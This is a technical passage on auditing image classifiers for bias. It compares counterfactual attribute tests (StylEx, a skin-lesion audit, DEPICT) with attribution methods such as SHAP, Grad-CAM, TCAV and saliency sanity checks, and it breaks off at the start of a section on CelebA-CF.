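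In the follow-up, Liang and colleagues found the directions for race and sex by labelling the generated faces with a classifier, a shortcut that the 2020 study had avoided because it could introduce bias. They also couldn't ensure that their annotators came from different parts of the world. People tend to be better at recognising faces from their own demographic group, so having annotators mostly from one group could make the "correct" answers less reliable for some faces. Liang and colleagues saw no sign of this in the ratings.

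### StylEx

All these rankings start from a list of attributes that somebody chose, so they can't include an influential attribute that nobody thought of. *Explaining in Style* (2021), a paper from Google, describes StylEx, a system that looks for such attributes automatically.

StylEx trains an image generator for the particular classifier under study. An encoder turns a photograph $x$ into a code, and the generator rebuilds the photograph from this code and the classifier's output $C(x)$. Training penalises the generator if the rebuilt image $x'$ looks different from the original, and also if the classifier responds to it differently:

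$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} = D_{\text{KL}}\bigl[C(x')\,\|\,C(x)\bigr]$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Without this second penalty, the generator might leave out small details that the classifier depends on. With an ordinary generator, for example, every retinal image came out healthy.

Inside the generator, a long list of numbers called style coordinates controls the look of the image. Some of them turn out to control a single recognisable feature, such as whether a cat's mouth is open. A procedure called AttFind searches for the coordinates that matter most to the classifier. To find what makes a face look "young" to an age classifier, it works like this:

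1. Collect images that the classifier labels "old".
2. In every image, move each coordinate up and then down, and record the change in the logit for "young".
3. Average the changes over all the images. Ignore any coordinate that raises the logit in both directions.
4. Choose the coordinate and direction with the largest average increase.
5. Remove the images in which this change raised the logit by more than a set amount, since the chosen coordinate already explains them.
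6. Repeat with the remaining images and coordinates until there are enough attributes or no images are left.

Because of the fifth step, the result isn't a simple ranking by average effect. If removing glasses and darkening grey hair both shift the classifier's score towards "young" for the same people, AttFind will choose one and may then skip the other for a weaker attribute that works on different people. A short list can therefore cover many kinds of faces, but an attribute low on the list may still have a large effect.

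A coordinate has no name, so people have to look at the edited images and say what changed. The paper reports two user tests. In one, people saw two animations of the same attribute and then had to pick which of two further animations also showed it, so guessing would have given 50 percent. The table also shows how often changing up to ten of the attributes flipped the classifier's decision:

| Classifier | Correct picks by users | Decisions flipped | Decisions flipped with an ordinary generator |
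|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (faces) | 96.0% | 83.2% | 82.7% |
| Age (faces) | 98.3% | 93.9% | 93.0% |
| Cat or dog | 93.3% | 25.0% | 15.7% |
| Healthy or sick leaf | 91.6% | 91.2% | 58.2% |
| Retinal disease | not tested | 100% | 0% |

In the other test, people described each change in one to four words. Everyone used the word "glasses" for the age classifier's top attribute. For every attribute tested but one, all the descriptions shared a word.

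The user tests show that people notice the same main change. They don't rule out smaller changes occurring with it, so an auditor would still have to check the edited pairs.

The results for faces suggest that outside auditors could use AttFind without access to the classifier's internals. Training the special generator requires that access, but an ordinary generator did almost as well on faces, and AttFind itself needs only the classifier's scores. However, with 5,000 coordinates and 250 images, the first round alone would take 2.5 million queries, which could be expensive on a commercial service.

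*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes a newer approach in which an AI agent proposes attributes a vision model may rely on, tests them, and revises its hypotheses when the results don't fit.

### The skin-lesion audit

Naming the changes is harder when the pictures are medical. In 2023, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues had two dermatologists name them for five classifiers that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless lookalikes (*Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*). Two of the classifiers came from smartphone apps. A journal version, *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*, appeared that December.

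For each classifier, the researchers trained generators to turn a photograph into two versions, one that the classifier would label benign and one it would label malignant. The dermatologists saw the pairs in random order, without knowing which image was which, and described in their own words every difference they noticed. They reviewed thousands of images, some taken with an ordinary camera and others with a dermatoscope, a magnifying device for examining skin.

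DeGrave and colleagues ranked the attributes by how often the dermatologists mentioned them. For every classifier, the difference they mentioned most often was how dark the lesion was. The classifiers usually scored darker lesions as more likely to be malignant, as dermatologists do. The exception was ModelDerm, which scored darker lesions as less likely to be malignant on dermatoscope images, a type that was not in its training data.

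Other influential attributes have less to do with cancer, including the pinkness of the surrounding skin, its texture and the amount of hair on it. Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024) quotes Roxana Daneshjou, a senior author, suggesting that a classifier might link hair with melanoma because many melanomas in its training images happened to be on hairy skin. In the audit, hair pushed the classifiers towards "benign" in most dermatoscope images, but sometimes towards "malignant" in ordinary photographs.

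In ordinary photographs, darker surrounding skin was the second most frequent difference and was consistently associated with "malignant". It was most prominent for a classifier trained only on images of light skin. The generators couldn't separate skin tone from lighting or camera exposure, so the audit doesn't establish that the classifiers responded to skin tone itself. A response to lighting or exposure could also put dark-skinned patients at a disadvantage, because many cameras handle dark skin poorly.

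How often dermatologists comment on an attribute does not measure how sensitive the classifier is to it. DeGrave and colleagues point out that the frequency also depends on how many images the attribute is relevant to, what the generator tends to change, and what dermatologists can see. A faint change that strongly affects the score may therefore go unmentioned.

The researchers shifted the colours of all 20,260 dermatoscope images by computer and recorded how the classifiers' scores changed. The directions matched the dermatologists' comments, with pinker images scored as more benign by one classifier and more malignant by another. But how often the dermatologists mentioned pinkness did not match how much it changed the scores. They mentioned it most often for the SIIM-ISIC classifier, in 42 percent of pairs, while the largest change in output was a fall of 0.17 in another classifier, DeepDerm.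 The researchers checked only colour in this way because they had no reliable method of editing most of the other attributes separately.

Researchers have since also checked edited medical images by scoring them with other classifiers. In *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*, three independent classifiers scored tissue images edited to change the original classifier's prediction, and their predictions moved in the same direction. This makes it less likely that the edits only exploited a quirk of one network, although the check would not detect a bias that all the classifiers share.

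### Shuffling and removing attributes

The methods so far measure changes in scores or errors when an attribute of a face changes. Permutation importance instead measures how much accuracy a classifier loses when an attribute no longer carries any information. With a table of data, the auditor shuffles one column, so that each person gets a random other person's value, and runs the classifier again. If $a$ is the original accuracy and $a_j$ the accuracy after shuffling column $j$, then

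$$I_j = a - a_j$$

If shuffling a column lowers accuracy from 90 to 86 percent, that column's importance is 4 points. The auditor repeats the shuffling many times and ranks the columns by their average importance.

Pixels can't be shuffled this way, because moving the pixels of one person's beard to another person's face doesn't give that person a beard. In *DEPICT*, Jabbour, Kondas and colleagues (2024) shuffled captions instead. They captioned each image with a list of its contents, shuffled one item, such as "chair", among the captions, and used a diffusion model to turn the captions into new images. They then compared the classifier's accuracy on these images with its accuracy on images made from the original captions.

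They tested the method on 100 classifiers for pictures of coloured shapes, each built so that the true weight of every shape was known. The method's importance values had a correlation of 0.92 with the true weights, compared with 0.73 for LIME and 0.08 for Grad-CAM, two common attribution methods.

Attributes are harder to rank for real photographs because a caption leaves out most of what they show. Jabbour and colleagues therefore recommend checking that the classifier is about as accurate on the generated images as on the real ones, and that shuffling one item leaves the others unchanged, since the ranking is unreliable if either check fails.

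A more basic limitation for fairness audits is that a low permutation importance doesn't show that a classifier ignores an attribute. Suppose a smile detector adds 0.2 to the score of anyone wearing a hat, and that hats are unrelated to smiling and to everything else in the pictures. Shuffling the hats changes which people the detector gets wrong, but the number of mistakes stays the same on average. Hats therefore have zero permutation importance, even though their score sensitivity is 0.2.

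To measure removal importance, also called occlusion, the developer trains a new model without the attribute and compares it with the original. This measures how much the developer would lose without the attribute, which can be very little even if the original model uses it heavily. If beards and moustaches nearly always occur together, a model trained without one can rely on the other, so each will seem unimportant. Shuffling a column without retraining avoids this problem when the model uses only one of two correlated attributes, because accuracy falls only when that one is shuffled.

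### Ranking by contribution to unfairness

An attribute can be important for accuracy and contribute nothing to a gap between groups, or the other way round. Little, Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Feature Importance Scores via Feature Occlusion and Permutation*, rank features by how much they contribute to the gap. If $B(f)$ is the bias of the original model and $B(f_{-j})$ the bias of a model trained without feature $j$, the score is

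$$\rho_j = B(f_{-j}) - B(f)$$

A negative score means bias falls when the feature is removed, so the feature was making the model less fair. A second version keeps the feature in the table but shuffles its values before training the new model. $B$ is demographic parity, which compares how often each group gets the favourable prediction.

Training a new model for every feature takes a long time, so Little and colleagues instead trained 2,000 small models, each on a random fifth of the people and a random fifth of the features. To score a feature, they compared the average bias of all 2,000 models with that of the models trained without it.

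They first tried both versions on invented data with ten features. The two features related to the protected attribute got strongly negative scores, as they should. On a well-known dataset for predicting whether people earn more than $50,000, being a husband contributed most to bias between women and men. Weekly working hours also contributed to bias, but removing them would reduce accuracy. On a credit risk dataset, the size and length of the loan helped accuracy without making the predictions less fair.

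The scores have the same weakness as other removal methods when another column also indicates a person's sex. Little and colleagues suggest shuffling related features together if the auditor knows which features are related.

Their tests used tables, not images, and an outside auditor usually can't retrain a company's classifier. But a rough version of the idea works with edited photographs. If an attribute has the same effect on everyone, its contribution to the gap in average scores is that effect multiplied by the difference in how common the attribute is between the groups. Suppose glasses raise the smile score by 0.10, and 25 percent of men and 20 percent of women wear them. Suppose lipstick raises the score by only 0.03, but 70 percent of women and no men wear it. Lipstick then contributes 0.021 to the gap, and glasses contribute 0.005 in the opposite direction.

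| | Effect on score | Women | Men | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 0.10 | 20% | 25% | 0.005 in favour of men |
| Lipstick | 0.03 | 70% | 0% | 0.021 in favour of women |

Glasses have more than three times the effect on a face, but lipstick contributes about four times as much to the gap.

### Rankings within groups

A single ranking for everyone can hide the fact that an attribute matters much more in one group than in another. Chang, Fishman and Neel (2024), in *Feature Importance Disparities for Data Bias Investigations*, search for such cases. If $F_i$ is the importance of a feature for person $i$, the disparity for a group $g$ of $n_g$ people is

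$$\left|\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} F_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i\right|$$

In an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork, the brightest students in the majority study finance, while the brightest in a small minority study mathematics. A program that looks for finance students will find most of the bright students but miss those in the minority. Studying finance is therefore a good sign of talent overall but a useless one within the minority.

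Chang and colleagues use an algorithm that searches combinations of race, sex, age and other characteristics without testing every combination. In about half of their tests, it found a larger disparity than they could find by looking at one characteristic at a time.

One case study examined a model that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. The number of previous offences was much more important to its predictions for a group that made up about 9 percent of the training data and consisted largely of Native American and African American men. The model was also about 1 percent less accurate for this group. Training a separate model for the group improved accuracy by 7 percent. The disparity could also lead researchers to ask whether the police had treated these men differently, which would affect both their recorded offences and the outcome the model predicts.

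Chang and colleagues stress that such a disparity doesn't prove unfairness, since a feature may simply be more informative in one group. They used tabular data and importance measures such as Shapley values. In an audit of edited photographs, the change in each person's score can replace $F_i$. An auditor of the smile detector could then check whether lipstick has an unusually large effect on, say, older women and, if so, examine that group's error rates first.

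## How attribute tests relate to attribution methods

Attribution methods in explainable AI are used to find out what a model's output depends on. They divide responsibility for a score among the parts of the input. For photographs, the parts are usually pixels or regions, and the result is a heatmap laid over the picture. Heatmaps and attribute tests can lead to different conclusions about the same classifier because they change different things and their numbers have different meanings.

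### Partial dependence

The closest relative of an attribute test is the partial dependence plot. An analyst with a table of data gives everyone the same value in one column, averages the model's outputs, and repeats this for other values. For the value $a$:

$$PD(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f\bigl(x_i^{(a)}\bigr)$$

Here $x_i^{(a)}$ is person $i$ with the attribute set to $a$ and everything else unchanged. A photograph has no makeup column to overwrite, so an image generator has to supply the edited versions. If every original face is bare and every edited one wears makeup, then score sensitivity is the difference between two points on the curve:

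$$S = PD(\text{makeup}) - PD(\text{bare})$$

Denton and colleagues moved each face the same distance from its starting point, so their curve plots the average score against the size of the shift. Score sensitivity is still the difference between two points on this curve. Joo and Kärkkäinen got their slopes by fitting a straight line to a similar curve, in which the share of photographs that receive a label replaces the average score.

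A test that compares only two values of an attribute can miss how the score changes between them. Suppose the average smile score is 0.40 for bare faces, 0.60 with light makeup and 0.50 with heavy makeup. Comparing bare faces with heavy makeup gives a difference of 0.10, half the effect of light makeup. A partial dependence curve also averages over faces, so it hides opposite effects on different people unless the analyst draws a separate line for each face.

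### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. SHAP, the best-known attribution tool, applies them to models. Suppose a classifier for "old" gives a face these scores:

| | No glasses | Glasses |
|---|---|---|
| No beard | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Beard | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Adding only the beard to the plain face raises the score by 0.1, and adding only the glasses raises it by 0.3. Adding both raises it by 0.7, which is 0.3 more than the 0.4 sum of their separate effects. This extra 0.3 is the interaction between the two attributes.

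The Shapley method adds the attributes in every possible order and averages what each contributes:

| Order | Beard adds | Glasses add |
|---|---|---|
| Beard, then glasses | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Glasses, then beard | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.45 |

The shares now add up to 0.7 because each attribute has received half of the interaction. But neither share equals the effect of any single edit. The beard's share is 0.25, while adding a beard to this face changes the score by either 0.1 or 0.4, depending on whether the face has glasses.

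With $n$ attributes, the share of attribute $i$ is

$$\varphi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The sum runs over every set $S$ of the other attributes, and $v(S)$ is the score when only the attributes in $S$ count as present. In the example, the remaining attributes were absent. SHAP usually keeps the person's own values for the attributes in $S$, draws the rest from other people in the data and averages the outputs (*Verified SHAP*, 2026). When $S$ contains one attribute, $v(S)$ is therefore a point on that attribute's partial dependence curve.

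This choice changes each attribute's share of the score. If half of people have beards and a fifth wear glasses, independently of each other, the average score is 0.34. For a person with both, the beard's share falls from 0.25 to 0.14 and the glasses' share from 0.45 to 0.42. The classifier is the same, but the person is now compared with an average person instead of a plain face. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that each definition of $v$ has its own Shapley values, and reviews work that found critical flaws in the most common definition.

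Mixing one person's attributes with another's can also produce odd combinations, such as a full beard with lipstick. *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis* (2025) warns that common versions of SHAP assume independent features and can mislead when features are correlated. Attribute tests have the same problem, since an edited face may have a combination of attributes that was rare in the classifier's training data. Denton and colleagues saw an advantage in this, because an auditor can test kinds of people who are underrepresented in the test photographs.

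### Gradients, regions and concepts

Gradient saliency works on single pixels. It measures how fast the logit $z$ changes when one colour value $x_i$ changes very slightly and all the others stay the same:

$$g_i = \frac{\partial z}{\partial x_i}$$

These are the responses $g_i$ that determine how far an editing artifact can move a score. Some versions use the score instead of the logit. The sigmoid is nearly flat at high scores, so the gradients for an obvious smile can be tiny even though the mouth determined the result.

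Integrated gradients address this by starting from a baseline image $\bar{x}$, often a black one, and adding up the gradients while the picture gradually fades in:

$$IG_i = (x_i - \bar{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(\bar{x} + \alpha(x - \bar{x})\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The pixels' attribution values add up to $f(x) - f(\bar{x})$. If the baseline $\bar{x}$ is black, a black pixel always gets a value of zero, because $x_i - \bar{x}_i$ is zero. A black beard could therefore determine the score but hardly appear on the map.

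LIME hides random selections of regions, runs the classifier on each damaged picture and fits a simple linear model to the scores:

$$f(x_m) \approx b_0 + \sum_r b_r m_r$$

Here $m_r$ is 1 if region $r$ is visible and 0 if it is hidden, so $b_r$ estimates how much region $r$ adds to the score. The estimates can change with how the analyst hides regions, and a linear model fits badly when regions interact.

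Grad-CAM looks inside the network. The last convolutional layer of an image network produces a stack of coarse grids $A^k$, each of which responds to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM weights each grid by the average gradient of the logit with respect to its $N$ cells, adds the grids up and sets negative totals to zero:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial z}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad \text{map} = \max\Bigl(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Bigr)$$

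ResNet-50, a widely used network, reduces a picture of 224 by 224 pixels to a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels, which may contain an entire mouth.

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, or TCAV, works with named concepts. The analyst collects pictures with and without makeup, say, and finds a concept direction $\mathbf{v}$ that separates the two sets in the network's internal activations, much as an auditor finds a latent direction in a generator's codes. TCAV then checks whether a tiny push along $\mathbf{v}$ would raise the logit for "smiling", and reports the share of pictures for which it would:

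$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\bigl[\nabla z(\mathbf{h}_i)\cdot\mathbf{v} > 0\bigr]$$

where $\mathbf{h}_i$ holds the activations for picture $i$. A result of 0.9 means that the push would raise the logit in 90 percent of pictures, by a lot or by almost nothing.

Denton and colleagues adapted the idea behind TCAV to an image generator. Their method produces edited pictures that people can inspect, and it needs only scores from the classifier. TCAV doesn't need a generator, but it requires access to the classifier's internals. Denton and colleagues suggest using TCAV to find a possible bias and edited faces to confirm it.

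| Method | What changes | What stays fixed | Meaning of the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute test | One attribute of a face | The rest of the face, if the edit works | Change in score |
| Partial dependence | One attribute, over many values | Everyone's other attributes | Average score at each value |
| Shapley values | Attributes or regions, in every order | Those already added | Average contribution to the score |
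| Gradient | One colour value, very slightly | All other colour values | Rate of change of the logit |
| Integrated gradients | The whole picture, from baseline to original | The path between the two | Share of the total change in score |
| LIME | Which regions are visible | The contents of visible regions | Estimated contribution of a region |
| Grad-CAM | Internal grids, very slightly | The picture and the network | Positive contribution of a grid cell |
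| TCAV | Internal activations, towards a concept | The picture and the network | Share of pictures whose logit would rise |

### What a heatmap leaves out

*DiffEx* (2025) criticises Grad-CAM and related methods for marking important regions without identifying the shape, colour or size that mattered. If a map for "attractive" highlights the hair, for example, the classifier may be responding to its colour, length, style or greyness. Age is even harder to identify from a map because it changes the skin, hair and outline of the face at once. A map that covers the whole face could come from a classifier that relies on age, sex or skin tone.

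Heatmaps also don't show whether an attribute raises or lowers the score. Grad-CAM discards negative totals, and many other heatmaps show only the size of each value. A signed gradient shows how brightening a pixel would affect the score, but not how adding lipstick would. An attribute test shows the direction directly, because it changes the attribute and records whether the score rises or falls.

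### Attention-IoU

Even so, researchers have tried to measure bias from heatmaps. Serianni and colleagues reasoned that a classifier with a gender bias might look at the same parts of a face to recognise blond hair as it does to recognise "male". Their measure, Attention-IoU, compares two Grad-CAM maps after scaling each so that its cells add up to 1:

$$B(M_1, M_2) = \frac{\sum_{ij} M_{1,ij}\,M_{2,ij}}{\sum_{ij}\left(\frac{M_{1,ij} + M_{2,ij}}{2}\right)^2}$$

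Identical maps score 1 and maps with no overlap score 0, but maps that overlap only partly can still score high. For example, if one map puts all its weight on a single cell and the other splits its weight equally between that cell and another, the score is 0.8.

Serianni and colleagues first tried the measure on pictures of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. As the share of training birds on their "usual" background rose from 50 to 100 percent, accuracy in the worst group fell from 0.81 to 0.21, and the overlap between the classifier's map and the bird fell from 0.72 to 0.42. The measure moved in the right direction, but accuracy fell by 74 percent and the overlap by 42 percent, which doesn't fit their description of the two declines as almost exactly proportional.

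On CelebA, the overlap between the map for "male" and the map for each of the other attributes ranged from 0.63 for black hair to 0.94 for lipstick. The networks used the eyes, eyebrows, nose and hair as well as the mouth to recognise lipstick, which suggests that they did so partly by recognising women.

Blond and wavy hair have similar correlations with "male" (0.34 and 0.37 in the networks' predictions), but their overlaps were 0.72 and 0.65. The researchers then varied these correlations in the training data and retrained the networks. The overlap for wavy hair followed the correlation closely, while that for blond hair hardly changed. The researchers suspect an unlabelled confounder for blond hair, in which case rebalancing the training data by sex might not remove the bias.

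Eyeglasses produced a false alarm. The maps for eyeglasses and "male" had an overlap of 0.86, but the correlation was only 0.26. Serianni and colleagues then trained separate networks on faces with and without glasses. Where glasses covered the eyes, the map for "male" moved to the mouth. The original networks had apparently used different features in the same place for the two attributes, a difference that a map doesn't show. An auditor could have checked this more directly by adding glasses to faces and recording the score for "male".

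For the CelebA attributes with a matching facial region, Serianni and colleagues found no strong relationship between an attribution map's overlap with that region and accuracy in the worst group. Lipstick had low overlap with the mouth but fairly high worst-group accuracy.

### FaceX

Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues (2024), in *FaceX*, set out to summarise thousands of heatmaps in one. They divide each picture into 19 regions, such as hair, upper lip and earrings, and calculate the average Grad-CAM value within each region. If $G$ is the map and $M_r$ is 1 inside region $r$ and 0 outside it, the value for one picture is

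$$\text{IoR}_r = \frac{\sum_{ij} G_{ij}\,M_{r,ij}}{\sum_{ij} M_{r,ij}}$$

They average this over all the pictures that contain the region and rank the regions. The ranking shows only which regions a network uses, so they also display the small patches of photographs with the highest values. A person then has to work out what the patches have in common.

To test the method, they trained classifiers for sex and age on skewed selections from CelebA. In one selection, 99 percent of the women and 1 percent of the men wore lipstick, so a good method should rank the lips near the top. Over 12 such experiments, the region with the planted shortcut had an average rank of 2.25, where random ordering would give 10. It came first for lipstick and smiles but only sixth for glasses in the classifier for sex.

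When Sarridis and colleagues planted two shortcuts at once, the better-ranked region had an average rank of 1.25 and the other 6.67. Both were in the top three in only 4 of 12 experiments. They think the networks learned the easier shortcut and had little need for the other. That is plausible, but the rankings alone can't show whether the network didn't learn the other shortcut or the attribution method didn't detect it. Adding a necklace to a face and rerunning the classifier would help show which.

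They also examined a sex classifier trained on CelebA with no planted shortcut. Lips ranked first and hair eighteenth out of 19. The low rank for hair is surprising, because Balakrishnan and colleagues' CelebA-trained classifier made more errors on women with short hair. The difference in networks may explain this, but so may the formula, which measures average attention per pixel. Hair can therefore receive more total attention than the lips and still rank far below them.

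### Starting from the changed decision

Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, run an attribute test in reverse. They encode a face with an image generator and adjust the code in whatever direction moves the classifier's score fastest, until a score below 0.5 reaches 0.75 or a higher one drops to 0.25. Then they measure which attributes changed. If $g_a$ is a second classifier's score for attribute $a$, its importance is

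$$\phi_a = g_a(x') - g_a(x)$$

This test names attributes and gives their directions, which a heatmap doesn't do, and the auditor doesn't have to choose an edit beforehand. On CelebA, makeup, lipstick and arched eyebrows were among the attributes most associated with "young", "attractive" and "female". But many attributes change together in these edits, so the classifier may have responded to only some of them.

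The explanations are also limited to the attributes on the list. In one case, the edit that changed a face's predicted sex cut off the hair below the ears, but hair length didn't appear among the explanations because CelebA has no label for it. StylEx avoids this by letting people name the changes afterwards.

### Sanity checks

A heatmap can look convincing but have little to do with the classifier. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains its decisions should change.

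The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the researchers randomised the network's layers. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, gave nearly the same map throughout, as did its combination with Grad-CAM. With integrated gradients, the signs of the values changed almost at once, but the outline of a bird in the test picture remained visible after the researchers had randomised many layers, and someone looking at the map could easily have taken it for a real explanation.

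In the other check, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network to memorise them. Its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels. Gradients and Grad-CAM again passed. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the picture, much like a simple edge detector, which uses no network.

Attribute tests are much less prone to this failure. Their results are differences between the network's scores, so erasing what the network has learned would almost certainly change them.

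Another way to check a heatmap is to remove the pixels it highlights and see whether the score falls. This resembles a paired-image audit. However, painting a region grey creates a picture unlike any in the training data, and the score may fall for that reason alone. Editing artifacts in an attribute test cause the same kind of error. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) notes that the results of removal tests depend on the size of the removed pieces and on what replaces them.

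Results for heatmaps also vary with the task. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) reports a negative result for heatmaps of programs that detect AI-made pictures, but limits its claim to that task. In tests on ordinary object recognition, several heatmap methods did better than a random map.

### Cues that nobody suspected

Much of the reputation of heatmaps comes from cases in which they exposed a shortcut, such as a classifier that recognised wolves by the snow behind them. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether heatmaps would help someone who didn't know what to look for. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class of training pictures. The tasks were estimating age from hand X-rays, grading knee arthritis, and recognising dog breeds.

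To confirm that a network relied on a planted cue, the researchers added the cue to images that the network had put in other classes. They counted the network as reliant if more than 85 percent of these images moved to the class associated with the cue, and as normal if fewer than 10 percent did. This percentage is a one-way flip rate, so an attribute test supplied the correct answers for judging the attribution methods. The test was unusually clean because a tag can be pasted onto an X-ray without an image generator.

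When the researchers knew about the tag and used pictures that contained it, the maps highlighted it, but they often highlighted it for normal networks too. For dog breeds, the researchers compared gradient maps with an ideal map that marked only the tag, on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. The maps scored 0.71 for the network that relied on the tag and 0.76 for the one that didn't. Neither the heatmaps nor TCAV reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers tested for it.

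They also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For a classifier that relied on a planted cue, people with no explanation gave a median of 4. Those who saw a heatmap or TCAV results gave 3, which isn't a clear rejection. When the researchers warned participants about possible cues, the median with TCAV fell to 2, but with heatmaps it stayed at 3.

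*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposed a different way to score the methods and concluded, more hopefully, that some explanations may detect unknown cues.

Attribute tests are no better than attribution methods at finding a cue that nobody suspects, since an auditor who hasn't thought of hospital tags won't add one to an image. Once the auditor suspects a cue, attribute tests have a clear advantage. Blurring the backgrounds and rerunning the classifier would have revealed its reliance on blur, which the attribution maps didn't show.

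### Salience and information

The planted cue in *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) was a translucent watermark on pictures of cats and dogs. It appeared on 80 percent of the dogs and 20 percent of the cats in one training set, on half of each in another, and on none in a third. The watermark helped to tell cats from dogs only in the first set, and networks trained on that set relied on it. Given one cat and one dog, they ranked the pair correctly 92 percent of the time on pictures watermarked in similar proportions, but only 79 percent of the time when the watermark was equally common on both animals.

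The maps barely reflected this difference. Five attribution methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance, whichever pictures the network had trained on. The presence of a watermark explained 45 to 67 percent of the variation in the area's importance, while whether it had been informative or merely common in training explained 2 to 3 percent. Reversing the colour scale, so that high numbers meant dark pixels, made some methods give the watermark less importance than the same area without one.

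Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mostly reflect bright or conspicuous parts of the picture, but their results allow a milder reading in one case. Networks trained without watermarks ranked 90 percent of pairs correctly on clean pictures and 87 percent when half the pictures had watermarks. The watermark evidently affected their scores, so a map that highlighted it wasn't entirely wrong. Clark and colleagues also ignored the signs of the maps' values, which might have carried some information.

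An attribute test has a related limit. Adding a watermark would show whether scores move towards "dog", but a shift wouldn't prove that the network had learned to link watermarks with dogs. The network might be reacting to something unfamiliar. Comparing the effect with that of another unfamiliar mark would help to distinguish these explanations.

### An impossibility theorem

Some attribution methods fail for mathematical reasons. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its values add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a baseline. It is linear if, when a model just adds up separate effects, it gives each feature the value it would have alone.

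Two classifiers can give the same attribution even when a small change in the attribute would move their scores in opposite directions. On the makeup curve, the smile score was 0.40 for a bare face, 0.60 with light makeup and 0.50 with heavy makeup. If makeup is the only feature and the bare face is the baseline, completeness requires the attribution for the heavily made-up face to be 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10. This value is positive, yet a little less makeup would raise the score. A different classifier with scores of 0.40, 0.45 and 0.50 gives the same attribution, but a little less makeup would lower its score.

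Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this happens very generally. Suppose a user wants to know whether small changes in a feature affect the score, and has only the attribution to go by. Let $p$ be the user's worst-case chance of being right about models where they have no effect, and $q$ the same for models where they do. If the range of possible models is rich enough, as it is for ordinary neural networks, then

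$$p + q \le 1$$

Tossing a coin achieves $p + q = 1$. The attribution also depends on how the model behaves at the baseline, which can be far from the picture in question. Plain gradients have no baseline and can be used to answer questions about sufficiently small changes.

Attribution methods could do better on the networks people train in practice than in a theorem's worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments. On three image datasets, SHAP, integrated gradients, LIME and two gradient methods all performed close to guessing. The features were single pixels, so the results may not carry over to whole regions of an image.

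Their alternative is to run the model on many changed inputs and look at the outputs. They calculate that for ten pixels, and a model whose output can't change too steeply, about 20,000 runs would detect an output change of more than 1 percent over 90 percent of the time. An attribute test is a small version of this, and testing one attribute takes far fewer runs than testing ten pixels.

But an attribute test measures only how the score differs between the levels tested. In the example, comparing a bare face with heavy makeup also gives 0.10 for both classifiers. An auditor who concluded from this that more makeup always raises the score would make the same mistake as a user of SHAP. Testing several levels of makeup avoids it.

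### Rankings that change with retraining

Retraining a model on the same data with a different random seed can change which feature comes out as most important. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, found unstable rankings in 68 percent of 77 public datasets. They also proved that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can reflect the individual model, stay the same after retraining and put every feature in order all at once. If two features carry the same information, one model may rely more on the first and a retrained model more on the second, so a ranking that reflects each model must change between them.

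They recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties between interchangeable features. This reduces reversals to under 1 percent, but the average describes a typical model from that training process, and an auditor usually cares about the one classifier a company has deployed. A ranking that changes with retraining may still be accurate for that classifier, as long as nobody applies it to the next version.

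The evidence comes from tabular data, but the argument also applies to rankings from attribute tests. One version of a classifier may respond mainly to beards and the next mainly to moustaches, so an auditor who ranks the two separately would have to repeat the edits after every retraining.

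## Why a classifier can pass an attribute test and still treat groups unequally

Even if a company retrains its classifier until making a face look more masculine or feminine hardly ever changes the predicted label, the classifier can still make far more mistakes on one sex than on the other. Jung and colleagues found this in a study first presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, using classifiers and an image editor from that time.

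### CelebA-CF and LFW-CF

Observational audits and paired-image audits usually use different pictures, so it is hard to tell why their results disagree. Jung and colleagues therefore edited test-set photographs from CelebA and Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), two collections that researchers already used to compare groups. The label was "blond hair" on CelebA and "smiling" on LFW.

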